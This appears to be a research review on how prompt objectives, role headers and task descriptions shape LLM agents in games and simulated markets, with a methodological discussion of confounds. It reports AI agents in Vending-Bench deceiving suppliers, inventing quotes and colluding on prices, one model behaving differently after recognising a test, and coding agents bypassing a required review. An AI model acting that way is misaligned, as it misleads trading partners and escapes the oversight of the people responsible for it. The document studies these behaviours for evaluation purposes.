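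The effects of aggression are harder to measure than those of the model because aggression wasn't randomly assigned. A random draw decided who got Haiku, so the people with each model should be alike on average, and many had Opus in one market and Haiku in another. Each person's negotiating instructions stayed the same in all four markets, so Anthropic could only compare people who wanted aggression with people who didn't, and those people differed in other ways. For instance, the aggressive sellers' asking prices were about $26 higher on average. Their items sold for about $6 more, but most of that gap disappeared once Anthropic accounted for asking prices.

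Even this correction is debatable. Removing the effect of asking prices is right if the aggressive sellers simply owned better things. But tough negotiators also often open with a high price, and if that is why asking prices were higher, the correction removes part of the effect of aggression. It is also unclear how Anthropic arrived at the $0.95 estimate, because its footnote describes a calculation based on the share of the gap between asking and minimum price that the agent captured, not a dollar amount.

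Claude's labels probably also contain mistakes, which would tend to make a real effect look smaller. The friendly participants may not have been seeking the best price. One wanted "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler", so an agent that sold his things cheaply could have been doing what he wanted.

The agents could follow instructions about style. One participant asked his agent to play an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it kept up the act through several negotiations. Eom and Khandwekar assigned the personas themselves in laboratory bargaining, and found that headstrong buyers paid far less than cooperative ones but closed fewer deals. Anthropic could run a similar test in its own market by adding the aggressive instruction to a random half of the prompts, just as it assigned Haiku at random.

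### "Do whatever it takes"

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, gives agents a much blunter objective. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, finding suppliers and ordering stock by email. Its score is its bank balance at the end. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes the objective, which is to "do whatever it takes" to maximise that balance. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email each other.

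Andon Labs has found a good deal of misconduct, but the kind and amount vary from model to model:

- Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less often than earlier models, and finds no sign of the deception they had used.
- According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion in Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also told a supplier, falsely, that a competing distributor was quoting lower.
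- Claude Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes too. As TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* recounts, it joined price agreements and broke 11 truces, compared with two by GPT and one by Kimi. At one point it recognised that price-fixing could violate US antitrust law, but it later moved towards similar agreements anyway.
- In the same competition, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).
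- In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported no collusion by any of these three models, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments.

The phrase "whatever it takes" doesn't change the outcome the agent should pursue, but it does seem to permit any means of reaching it. These reports compare models rather than objectives, so they don't establish whether the phrase caused the earlier models to collude. Those models might have colluded under a milder instruction too. If the wording stayed the same throughout, it wasn't enough to make the September models collude.

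In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 a milder instruction for running a real shop in Anthropic's office: "your task is to generate profits". But the shop used an older model and had real customers, so it can't serve as the control that the simulation lacks. A proper control would run the same model in the same simulation, with only "whatever it takes" deleted from the prompt.

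*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of the Arena, also suggests that circumstances affect how agents behave. The researchers examined 2,583 emails between agents running on 13 models in 20 simulated years. They had a language model label each email and checked factual claims against the simulator's records. They classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned for containing threats, manipulation, proposals to fix prices or false claims. False claims were the most common. In one price-fixing email, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed that a competitor charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water.

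The prompts told agents to run their businesses profitably, and Li and colleagues found no instructions in them for or against deception or collusion. The odds of a misaligned email were 1.58 times as high when the sender was low on stock, and 1.65 times as high when it had just received a misaligned email. Multiplying the odds by 1.65 would raise a 12% chance to about 18%. Li and colleagues present these only as associations, but the agents' conduct did vary while their objective stayed the same. *CoffeeBench* (2026), in which six agents run farms, roasteries and shops to maximise their own net income, similarly finds that misconduct depends on the trading partner as well as on the agent that proposes it.

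Newer models may also realise that they are in a test. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, relays a report by Andon Labs that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the benchmark and remembered details from the paper about it. The model suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt, and it treated customers' complaints as exam questions. It also placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts, and it finished 12th. An agent that thinks its suppliers are fictional may lie to them more readily, or it may behave unusually well because it expects its honesty to be graded. Either way, its conduct would be a poor guide to how it follows the same objective in a real business.

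### Preferences trained into the model

A developer can also train the objective into the model. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o by training it further on a small set of examples. They worked out the best moves in games such as the prisoner's dilemma for two kinds of player, then trained a separate copy of the model on each player's moves. One player cares only about its own payoff. The other also considers what would happen if everybody acted as it does, as the universalisation sentence in GovSim prompts agents to do. Piche and colleagues also trained models to be selfish or cooperative, but they rewarded the outcomes of play instead of showing worked solutions.

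Lu and colleagues then had the models set prices in a repeated market with two sellers. They used prompts that implicitly encouraged collusion and others that stressed competition:

| Model | Prompts that encourage collusion | Prompts that stress competition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4o | Near the monopoly price | Slightly above the competitive price |
| Trained to be selfish | Moderately above the competitive price | At the competitive price |
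| Trained to be moral | Above the competitive price, but the lowest of the three | Well below the competitive price |

Fine-tuning changed prices under both kinds of prompt and made the agents less sensitive to wording, but the prompts still affected every model's prices. The price difference between the two kinds of prompt was largest for ordinary GPT-4o and smallest for the moral model. A business that bought the selfish model could still push its prices above the competitive level with a few sentences in the prompt.

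The selfish model charged less than ordinary GPT-4o. This may seem odd, because two sellers earn more when both keep prices above the competitive level, so a far-sighted selfish agent has reason to charge more. One possible explanation is that the selfish solution to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma maximises the immediate payoff, and a model trained on such solutions might do the same in a market that lasts many periods.

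The moral model's low prices are stranger. Economists usually write this kind of preference as

(1 − κ) · (own payoff) + κ · (own payoff if the other player did the same)

where κ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the moral concern. Suppose a seller in Fish and colleagues' market applies the rule to itself and its rival. With κ at 0 it behaves selfishly. With κ at 1 it asks which price would earn it the most if both sellers charged it, and the answer is 1.92, the monopoly price. A moral seller of this kind should therefore charge more than a selfish one, but Lu and colleagues' moral model charged less.

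Perhaps the model included customers among the people its rule should protect. Or it may have learned from the examples to give things up for others in general, and a low price looks like a sacrifice. Researchers could test this by having the trained model bid in the auction, where the other side is a single seller instead of the public. The model should bid high if it is protecting the other side of the market, and low if it applies the formula only to its fellow bidder.

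## How role headers, objectives and task descriptions combine

A model reads its role header, objective and task description as one text, so how it interprets one part can depend on the others. The parts sometimes conflict, as when the line "You are cooperative." clashed with the goal sentence in the interrogation game. They also often change together, as the header and objective did in the road negotiations. A prompt can also state the same objective several times, or leave open a choice that affects the model's behaviour.

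### The same objective more than once

Researchers sometimes repeat a selfish objective in a prompt because they worry that the model will be too generous. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) does this in a two-agent trading game. Its system prompt opens with "You are a selfish agent who only cares about your own score", then tells the agent to maximise that score, and ends with a reminder that the agent is selfish.

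The players cross a small board of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, so they often need each other's chips. A player scores 20 points for reaching the goal plus 5 for each chip left over, but nothing if they don't reach it.

The header repeats the objective and adds an instruction to cooperate only if the agent "will strictly benefit". Suppose one player can finish alone and the other needs a single red chip. If the first player swaps a red chip for a blue one, its own score stays the same and the other's can rise from 0 to 70. The first player would be indifferent to this swap if it had only the objective, but should refuse it if it obeys the header.

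Six models given this wording behaved very differently from one another. In the main version of the game, players promise to pay for some of each other's steps and can later break those promises. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1% of its promises and Qwen-3-30B broke 94%. On boards where neither player could finish alone, two copies of Haiku averaged 70 points each, the most that both can get, while two copies of Qwen averaged 5.8. When moving first against GPT-4.1, Qwen averaged 51.5 points and Haiku averaged 63.0. Qwen's selfish play lowered its own score, as happened with the selfish characters that GPT-3.5 played.

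The two Llama models erred in the other direction. In games they could finish alone, they made more trades that brought them no gain or a loss than the other models did. Wyse and colleagues attribute this to an overly prosocial tendency that persisted despite the selfish prompt, though some of it could be bad arithmetic. In one published negotiation, GPT-4.1 mixed up the colours of the squares and wrongly concluded that it could finish without help. Calling an agent selfish a second time won't correct that sort of mistake. The experiment had no version with fewer mentions of selfishness, so the effect of the repetition is unknown.

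A prompt can also repeat an objective and still include text that works against it. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026), models replayed an experiment in which hundreds of people played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a network. The role header tells the agent to maximise its total earnings, and a separate goal line repeats this. But the system text begins "You are not expected to behave in any particular way", and the rules point out that two neighbours "will globally earn more" if both cooperate. The prompt as a whole is therefore much less clearly selfish than the role header alone.

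On a grid where each agent had about four neighbours, agents running on Llama 4 cooperated 29% of the time, compared with 37% for the human participants. It would be easy to conclude that the agents partly ignored their objective, but the payoffs make this uncertain:

| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 7 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 10 | 0 |

A selfish agent gains by defecting only if at least one neighbour cooperates. If all its neighbours defect, it earns nothing whether it cooperates or defects. Some of the 29% cooperation may therefore reflect indifference between the two choices.

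Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also told the agent that it was a high school student, a man or a woman, and the results stayed much the same. But levels of cooperation differed markedly across nine models playing the same game.

### Six stories with the same payoffs

Changing the story in a prompt usually changes both the role header and the wording of the objective. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) built 48 prompts by combining six stories with four games, each with and without messages between the players. Economists use "cheap talk" to mean non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs. The games were the prisoner's dilemma and three others that arrange the same four payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0) differently. Each game's payoffs stayed the same across all six stories.

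Every story gives the agent a selfish objective. The agent may be a chief executive told to maximise the firm's profit, a diplomat told to maximise a nation's prosperity and influence, or a friend told to maximise "your personal satisfaction score". Each prompt adds that the other player has a similar aim, "which may come at your expense".

The four models were small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, far less capable than current commercial models. The main measure was how often an agent changed its move from one round to the next. On average, agents did so 64% of the time without messages and 19% of the time with them.

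Messages made Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3 play more steadily in every story and every game. For Gemma 2 and Falcon 3, the effect depended on the story. The table counts only statistically significant changes across the eight combinations of these two models with the four games.

| Story | What the agent maximises | Steadier with messages | Less steady with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Its total score | 7 of 8 | 0 |
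| Business | Its firm's profit | 5 of 8 | 0 |
| Environmental policy | Its company's competitive position | 5 of 8 | 0 |
| International relations | Its nation's prosperity and influence | 5 of 8 | 0 |
| Friendship | Its own satisfaction | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Team at work | Its own career advancement | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

In the bottom two stories, the header suggests loyalty but the objective doesn't. A model told to play a close friend who cares only about his own satisfaction might waver between the two readings when a message arrives. Alternatively, the "friends" may already have played steadily without messages, leaving little for messages to improve. This breakdown covers only changes of move, so it doesn't show whether friends cooperated more than rival executives.

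A clear objective didn't guarantee sensible play. In the game Harmony, move A earns 5 or 3 and move B earns 1 or 0, so a selfish agent should choose A every time. Without messages, Qwen changed its move 99.8% of the time and earned 2.4 points per round out of a possible 5. With messages, it earned 4.7. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the model may tend not to repeat its last answer, regardless of its goal.

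Some of the benefit of messages seems to come from having any extra text. The researchers took finished games, replaced the partner's latest message, and measured how likely the model then was to choose each move. With Falcon, unrelated text beginning "The sky is blue. Grass is green." reduced the expected switching by 4.8 percentage points, and the partner's real message reduced it by 4.4. With Qwen, the real message reduced it by 12.9 points and the unrelated text by 7.4. Adding a sentence to a prompt may therefore have an effect that has little to do with what the sentence means.

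### A partner with the agent's own name

The task description usually describes the other player, and this can change which actions serve an objective. Long and Teplica told some models that they were playing a public goods game with themselves, and others that their partner was another AI agent. In the first two studies, the claim that models were playing themselves was false, because GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B. Each player received 10 points a round for 20 rounds and had a collective goal, a selfish goal or no goal.

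A selfish agent has a possible reason to give more to a copy of itself. Suppose it believes that the copy will make the same choice. If both give x points, each ends the round with

10 − x + (1.6 · 2x)/2 = 10 + 0.6x

so giving all 10 points yields 16 instead of 10. This works only if the copy has the same goal, which the prompt doesn't mention. An agent with a collective goal needs no such argument. Each point it gives raises the two players' total by 0.6, whoever the partner is and whatever the partner does, so learning that the partner is a copy gives it no reason to hold back.

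The table shows how many more points per round each model gave when it was told it was playing itself. Each figure is the average of the differences that Long and Teplica report for the three goals the model's partner could have.

| Model | First study: collective / no goal / selfish | Reworded study: collective / no goal / selfish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.1 / +0.9 / +2.1 | −0.6 / −0.4 / −0.4 |
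| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.2 / +0.4 / +3.4 | −0.9 / −0.1 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 / −0.3 / +3.4 | −0.3 / −0.3 / −0.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.7 / +0.3 / −0.4 | +0.4 / +0.1 / −0.3 |

In the first study, three of the four models gave less to a supposed copy under a collective goal and more under a selfish one, though Claude's decrease was close to zero. The argument about copies fits the increase but not the decrease. Long and Teplica wonder whether the agents with a collective goal gave less in case their partner defected, but that risk gives an agent trying to maximise the total no reason to give less.

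Llama seems to be an exception, probably because the name affected Qwen and Llama then matched what Qwen did. When Llama's figures are grouped by Qwen's goal instead of Llama's own, they show the same pattern as Qwen's: 1.6 points less with a collective partner and 2.3 more with a selfish one. Llama was also the only model without a gap of 2 to 3 points in the first round, before either player had seen the other's choices.

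The opposite effects of the two goals mostly vanished in the reworded study. A third study used the new wording with four real copies of one model. Agents with a collective goal then gave more among "selves" instead of less, with Claude giving up to about 2.5 points more and Llama up to 1.5 more. Selfish Qwen agents also gave more, selfish Llama agents gave less, and GPT-4o showed no significant difference. The reversal in the first study seems to depend on its particular prompts.

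Those prompts also differed in where the goal appeared, which might matter. The goal was the first sentence when the partner was unnamed and the second when the partner was named. When neither player had a goal, only the partner's description changed, and the models' contributions differed by at most about half a point.

Even a few words about the partner can affect an agent's behaviour. In the network experiment of Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, the rules refer to the agent's neighbours and add "which are humans" in brackets. The researchers report that this affected behaviour substantially but don't give the size of the effect.

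### Drifting into the partner's role

In a long conversation, the partner's words can take up far more of the text than the role header. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) studies negotiations between a customer's agent and a seller's agent over a hotel room, a car or industrial supplies. Each system prompt has separate slots for the agent's identity, its instructions and a private formula for its score, and includes the sentence "Your goal is to MAXIMIZE your utility score."

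Some agents nevertheless began to talk like the other side. In one example, a customer's agent started offering hotel packages, and the hotel's agent accepted one. The researchers call this echoing. Customer agents did it more often than seller agents, and it began at about the eighth turn on average.

Averaged over the three settings, the rate of echoing ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64 to 73% of conversations in every setting, and GPT-5 in 2 to 10%. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of conversations about buying a car but only 17% of those about buying supplies. These models are all out of date. A language model did the counting, though it agreed with human readers about 91% of the time. The counts cover only the 93% of conversations that ended in a deal, so a developer who tracked only completed deals would have missed the problem.

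Shekkizhar and colleagues tried several remedies:

- **More reasoning.** Models that reasoned before answering echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for those that didn't. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high made no difference.
- **A stronger header.** The longest version tells the customer's agent that "you are not responsible for the hotel's business success". It helped somewhat with some models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed above 60%.
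- **Restating the role in every reply.** Agents had to fill in a short field with their own role before writing each message. Echoing fell to about 9%.

The 9% comes from GPT and Claude Sonnet models only, so GPT-4o's earlier rates of 17 to 58% are a fairer comparison than Gemini's 70%. The improvement still looks large. A role field puts the agent's identity right next to the message it is about to write, while a header may be thousands of words back. That would explain why repetition helped here when a longer header did little, although the experiment doesn't test this directly. The researchers also tried refreshing the agents' identities every few turns, but this disrupted the conversations.

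### Rules about asking and rules about helping

When an objective leaves an agent indifferent between two actions, the working rules in the task description may determine which one it takes. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) have two agents work on the same code files. Each agent scores points only for its own tasks. One agent, the requester, needs a change to a file that belongs to the other. It can't edit the file itself and is instructed to send such changes through a reviewer. After two practice tasks, the reviewer stops responding.

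The owner can still edit its own file. The researchers call it a favour when the owner makes the change for the requester, because the owner gains nothing and the change skips the review. In some tasks, which they call traps, the most obvious edit also breaks a service belonging to a team that isn't there to object, although a safe alternative always exists.

Favours were common in all four models tested. GPT-6 Luna did them in about 70% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 29%. Claude's favours almost never caused harm, but up to 75% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's favours on trap tasks broke the absent team's service.

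Choudhury and colleagues then tried different rules with GPT-6 Luna:

| Condition | Tasks with a direct request to the owner | Tasks with a favour | Harmful share of favours on trap tasks | Requester's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra rule | 42.5% | 86% | 44.7% | 86% |
| Send requests only to the reviewer | 0% | 61% | 44.4% | 61% |
| Do only your own task | 25.5% | 0% | No favours | 0% |
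| No shared message channel | 38% | 20% | 33.3% | 20% |

With the rule about requests, requesters stopped asking owners directly, but owners could still read the messages to the reviewer and volunteered favours. There were fewer favours than before, but each was as likely to do harm. Assuming favours were as common on trap tasks as on other tasks, harmful favours fell from about 38 to 27 per 100 traps.

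The rule that agents do only their own task eliminated favours and the harm they caused. Choudhury and colleagues conclude that restricting helpers works better than restricting how agents ask. They stress that owners still finished all their own tasks. Requesters, however, finished none, because the reviewer never came back. A company might well prefer a stalled task to an unreviewed change, but under this rule requesters can't finish their tasks when the proper route is closed.

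Telling agents about the harm their favours caused preserved more of the help than penalising them for it. In a separate set of trap tasks, 43.9% of favours did harm. A penalty for harmful favours reduced this share to 24.1%, but the favour rate also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic reports that identified the edit responsible for a failure reduced the share to 20.7%, and the favour rate rose to 87%. Apparently the owners had done harm because they didn't know about the damage, not because they objected to protecting the absent team.

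GPT-6 Luna's favour rate fell from 86% when the owner had 15 turns per task to 43% with eight turns and zero with four, even though owners still completed 98% of their own tasks. When the researchers kept the four-turn limit but added an instruction to help where possible, the rate rose to 87%. Helping seems to be this model's default when it has turns to spare, but either a turn limit or one sentence can override it.

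### Requests that compete with the system prompt

Developers train models to rank the system prompt above user messages, for example by rewarding them for following the higher-ranked of two conflicting instructions. Usually, the developer's instructions rank above the user's, and text from tools or other agents has no authority of its own.

Ranking instructions by source can't resolve a conflict within a single message. For example, if a developer's prompt has a role header that says "close friend" and an objective of personal satisfaction, both instructions have the same rank because they come from the same source. Which one has more influence then depends on the model.

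The favour experiment is closer to a test of conflicting messages, because one agent's request competes with another agent's standing instructions. Without an extra rule, the four models' owners granted between 39% and 97% of direct requests and rarely refused outright. When instructed to do only their own task, which specifically ruled out favours, GPT-6 Luna's owners received direct requests in about 51 of 200 tasks and granted none. The objective alone did not prevent favours, since doing one didn't lower the owner's score.

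Echoing is harder to prevent by ranking instructions, because the hotel's agent doesn't order the customer's agent to change sides and so gives it no lower-ranked instruction to reject. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training for conversations with people may make models too accommodating towards other agents. If so, a model could rank every explicit instruction correctly and still switch to the other agent's side.

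Models can also mistake automatic text for somebody's wishes. In Long and Teplica's first study, the program repeated the rules and the partner's name every round, and Claude Sonnet 4 occasionally took the repetition as a hint from a person. In one game it remarked on "the SEVENTH reminder" and what it saw as a growing emphasis on competition. In another it concluded that the human wanted it to reconsider its strategy. Such remarks appeared in only a few dozen of many thousands of rounds, but they were partly why Long and Teplica dropped the reminders from the second study.

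None of these experiments put a selfish objective in one message and a cooperative one in another. A direct test would place "maximise your own payoff" in the system prompt and "maximise the total for both players" in the user's message, then swap them. An agent that ranks instructions by source should follow the system prompt both times. If it cooperated both times, its default behaviour would be the more likely explanation. If it followed the user's message both times, it may have given the most weight to the most recent instruction.

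## When a changed prompt counts as a controlled manipulation

Most experiments on objectives rest on the same inference. Two prompts differ, the agents behave differently, and the researchers conclude that the objective caused the difference. The conclusion follows only if five things are true:

1. The difference in behaviour is too large to be chance, and the model stayed the same throughout.
2. The two prompts differ only in the objective.
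3. The model reads the objective the way the researchers meant it.
4. The new objective doesn't change what the model assumes about the rest of the situation.
5. Other wordings of the same objectives would give similar results.

Anyone who has both prompts can check whether only the objective differs. Misreadings are harder to spot. In the interrogation game, for example, a model may have taken "You are cooperative" to mean that it should help the police. Even near-synonyms can have different effects, since "collective" produced less cooperative strategies than "altruistic" did. If any of the five conditions fails, the objective may still have had an effect, but the experiment doesn't show how large it was.

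### Information equivalence

The fourth condition comes from survey research. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) examines studies that describe an imaginary situation and vary one detail. In its main example, people read about a country developing nuclear weapons and decide whether they would support attacking it. Some read that the country is a democracy and others that it is not. The researchers want to know how democracy affects support for an attack, but readers also use this detail to guess where the country is. If fewer people support attacking the democracy, they may be reacting to where they think it is.

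Dafoe and colleagues call the missing condition information equivalence. Let Z be the version of the text (0 or 1) and B the reader's beliefs about everything except the feature under study. The condition is that, for every reader,

B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0)

When this fails, the measured effect may differ from the feature's own effect, even in direction. Random assignment doesn't help, because the text itself creates the extra beliefs. Dafoe and colleagues expect readers to infer whatever usually accompanies the feature in the real world, so researchers can often predict what will go wrong. Yet they found that researchers had shown any awareness of the problem in only 14% of the scenario-based survey experiments they reviewed.

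An objective can change an agent's beliefs about its partners in the same way. In the simple collective-risk game with four players, for example, an agent told to maximise the group's total should contribute if the chance that its unit is decisive is above 1/8. The unit is decisive when exactly one of the other three contributes. If each of them does so independently with probability q, the chance of this is

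3q(1 − q)²

At q = 0.5, the chance that the agent's unit is decisive is 37.5%, so the agent should contribute. But suppose the agent assumes that its partners share the group objective, and so expects each to contribute with probability 0.9. The chance is then only 2.7%, and the agent should keep its unit. An experimenter might conclude that the agent had ignored the group objective, although it was following the objective correctly.

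Dafoe and colleagues recommend placebo tests, which ask subjects about something the change in the text should not affect. A good question for an agent, asked in a separate call, is what instructions its partners received. If agents with different objectives give different answers, the prompts are not information equivalent. Matching answers are weaker evidence of equivalence, because the agents' beliefs may differ on something nobody asked about.

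### A price that changed the whole shop

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, showed that changing a single number in a prompt can break information equivalence. They had GPT-4o mini, now long out of date, play a grocery store customer and asked whether the customer would buy each of 40 products at eleven prices, from zero to twice the usual price. For any one product, the prompts differed only in the price.

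In a matching survey of about 1,000 Americans, people bought less as the price rose. The simulated customers bought more at first and then less, even when the researchers left out the price of zero. To find out why, Gui and Toubia had the model fill in details that the prompt left open. At higher prices, it gave a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for a rival brand and a longer shelf life for the product. Changing the price therefore also changed the simulated market, and a high price looks less unusual when other prices are high too.

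Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguity. A prompt that gives a price of $8 could mean that an experimenter set that price, or that the customer found it on the shelf. In the second case, the price is also a clue about the shop. In causal notation, the first reading corresponds to P(buy | do(price)) and the second to P(buy | price). The answers differ but the prompt is the same, so even a perfect model can't get both right. An objective can be ambiguous in the same way. "Maximise your own profit" could be an instruction that a researcher chose at random, or a sign that the agent works in a highly competitive market.

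One solution is to specify the missing details, but a model may then give them too much weight. When Gui and Toubia fixed the price of a rival to Coca-Cola at $8.26, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the rival. Real shoppers pay less attention to such comparisons. In another test, the researchers started with 14 demographic facts about each customer and added a score for how readily the person spends money. This cut the average error in predicted purchase rates from 0.225 to 0.097. After they added ten more facts, the error was back up to about 0.20.

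Gui and Toubia prefer to tell the model about the experiment, an approach they call unblinding. In the prompt, they explain that the price is drawn at random, give the range of possible prices and add that the customer sees only one of them. This reduced the error in every model they tested, by between 1% and just over 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the error fell from 0.532 to 0.397.

Unblinding the prompt has a drawback. Researchers usually hide an experiment's design because people who know it may do what they think the researcher wants, and a model told the design might do the same. The unblinded prompt also changes the role header from "You, AI, are a customer" to one that makes the model "an expert in predicting customer behavior". Some of the improvement may come from this new role, so the comparison is itself a compound treatment.

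The change of role also makes this remedy hard to use for experiments on objectives, because an expert's prediction of how a selfish agent would play may not match what the model does when it is the agent.

Dafoe and colleagues' surveys also tested scenarios in which chance decides the detail being varied. In the farm game, the prompt could read: "The four managers drew lots for their instructions. Yours is to earn as much as you can for your own farm." An agent that believed this would have no reason to infer anything about its neighbours from its own objective. In the surveys, this approach tended to reduce differences in all the background beliefs. Specifying details reduced differences only in beliefs about those details and closely related ones, and asking people to think about the scenario in the abstract didn't work. However, managers rarely draw lots for their goals, so a model might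 suspect that it is being tested.

### Confounds in earlier experiments

A confound is anything other than the objective that differs between two conditions and could explain the difference in behaviour. Six kinds come up repeatedly in experiments on objectives:

| Confound | What changes along with the objective | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Compound treatment | Several features of a character | The "ruthless equities trader" and the social worker also had different jobs and tastes for risk |
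| Action hint | Advice about which move to make | The long-run objective in the resource auction came with advice to signal with low bids |
| Tone and length | How forceful or detailed the prompt is | In the games between programs, the deceptive objective had the longer prompt |
| Test cue | Signs that somebody is studying the agent | The selfish goal in the collective-risk game came with a mention of a paid economics experiment |
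| Unequal wording | Sentences that should match across conditions | The road negotiations used "harms" in one condition and "reduces the road share" in another |
| Model update | The model behind the same product name | Three versions of GPT-3.5 responded differently to the same selfish characters |

Even changes that seem trivial can have large effects. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes an experiment in which GPT models judged moral dilemmas, and relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of their preferences. Lin also cites accuracy differences of up to 76 percentage points from formatting alone. These are extreme examples, but many of the effects of objectives in earlier experiments were much smaller than 76 points.

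Model updates are easy to miss because providers don't always announce them. If researchers run all the selfish games one week and all the cooperative ones the next, an update in between will look like an effect of the objective. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends recording the model version and the date of each query. Running both conditions on the same days in random order would also help, since an update would then affect both.

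### Work that helps everyone

Prompts that differ in only one numbered item can still contain an action hint. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) put five agents in a grid world with hidden rules. One of their games, OpenCleanup, is a version of Cleanup in which agents score only for the apples they eat. To confirm that the game is a social dilemma, they prompted some agents to be cooperators and others to be defectors, all running on GPT-6 Luna. The two prompts differ only in the item that describes the agent's role.

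The defector's item includes the sentence "Your goal is to eat as many apples as you can yourself." In the cooperator's item, the agent cares more about the group's total than its own score and is willing to spend its time on "work that helps everyone". Both prompts include the earlier sentence "Cleaning the river helps everyone", so the cooperator's item comes close to naming the action. A cooperator that cleans the river may have worked out that cleaning raises the group's total, or it may just have connected the two phrases.

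The items also differ in length, with 49 words for the cooperator and 29 for the defector. Only the defector's item has a sentence that begins "Your goal is". The cooperator's describes a caring character, which is closer to a role header than to an objective.

These differences don't undermine Guo and colleagues' own test, which only needed some agents that cooperated and some that didn't. They found that a defector with four cooperators earned more than the members of a fully cooperative team. But a single cooperator among four defectors earned more than the members of a team of five defectors, because apples don't grow unless somebody cleans. A selfish agent therefore has a reason to clean if it expects nobody else to. This makes it hard to use the same prompts to measure the effect of an objective, because cleaning can come from concern for the group, self-interest or the hint.

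The researchers' other game, OpenHarvest, has no such job. Its agents share an orchard where an eaten apple grows back only if others remain nearby, so cooperating means leaving apples on the trees. The cooperator's item still mentions work that helps everyone, although the game has no obvious work of this kind. But the item also mentions giving up some of one's own points, which hints at restraint.

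A better-matched item for the cooperator would copy the structure of the defector's: "You care only about the group's total score. Your goal is for the five agents together to eat as many apples as they can. Which agent eats them does not matter to you." Researchers could compare how much agents clean with this item, with the original and with no role item. Guo and colleagues already ran GPT-6 Luna without a role item in their main experiment. If agents cleaned as much with the new item as with the original, the hint was probably unnecessary.

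### Separating the header from the objective

When a header and an objective change together, researchers can separate their effects by testing all four combinations. Here is an example with invented cooperation rates:

| | Own-gain objective | Fair objective |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested header | 30% | 50% |
| Fair header | 60% | 90% |

A study that compared only the fully selfish prompt with the fully fair one would find a gap of 60 points, but those prompts differ in both header and objective. Changing the objective from own gain to fair adds 20 points under the self-interested header and 30 under the fair header, an average of 25. Changing the header from self-interested to fair adds 30 points with the own-gain objective and 40 with the fair objective, an average of 35. Attributing the whole gap to the objective would therefore overstate its average effect by a factor of 2.4.

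The two elements also strengthen each other. If F is 1 for a fair objective and H is 1 for a fair header, and each is otherwise 0, the table follows the formula

cooperation = 30 + 20F + 30H + 10FH

The last 10 points appear only when both elements are fair. The averages of 25 and 35 each include half of these points by convention, so they may not be the numbers a developer needs. For example, a developer who has to keep the self-interested header can expect the fair objective to add 20 points, rather than the average of 25.

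Testing all four combinations doesn't require many more games. If a researcher divides 400 games with one decision each equally among the four prompts, the standard error (the typical error due to chance) for the objective's average effect is about 4.4 points. Using all 400 on the two extreme prompts reduces the standard error to 3.9 points, but measures only the combined effect of both changes.

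One drawback is that some combinations contradict themselves. If a prompt tells the model that it is a fair negotiator and that it should take as much as possible, the result partly reflects how the model handles contradictions. The number of prompts also doubles with each added element, so varying the task description as well would require eight.

### More games cannot replace more wordings

Even with all four combinations, an experiment may use only one sentence for each objective. Suppose each wording raises or lowers the cooperation rate by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 points. If a researcher uses m wordings per condition and divides N games equally among them, the standard error of the difference between two conditions is

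√(2 × (10²/m + 50²/N))

The 50 is the standard deviation, in percentage points, of a single yes-or-no choice when agents cooperate about half the time. The formula gives these standard errors, in points:

| Games per condition | 1 wording | 4 wordings | 16 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.8 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 14.3 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
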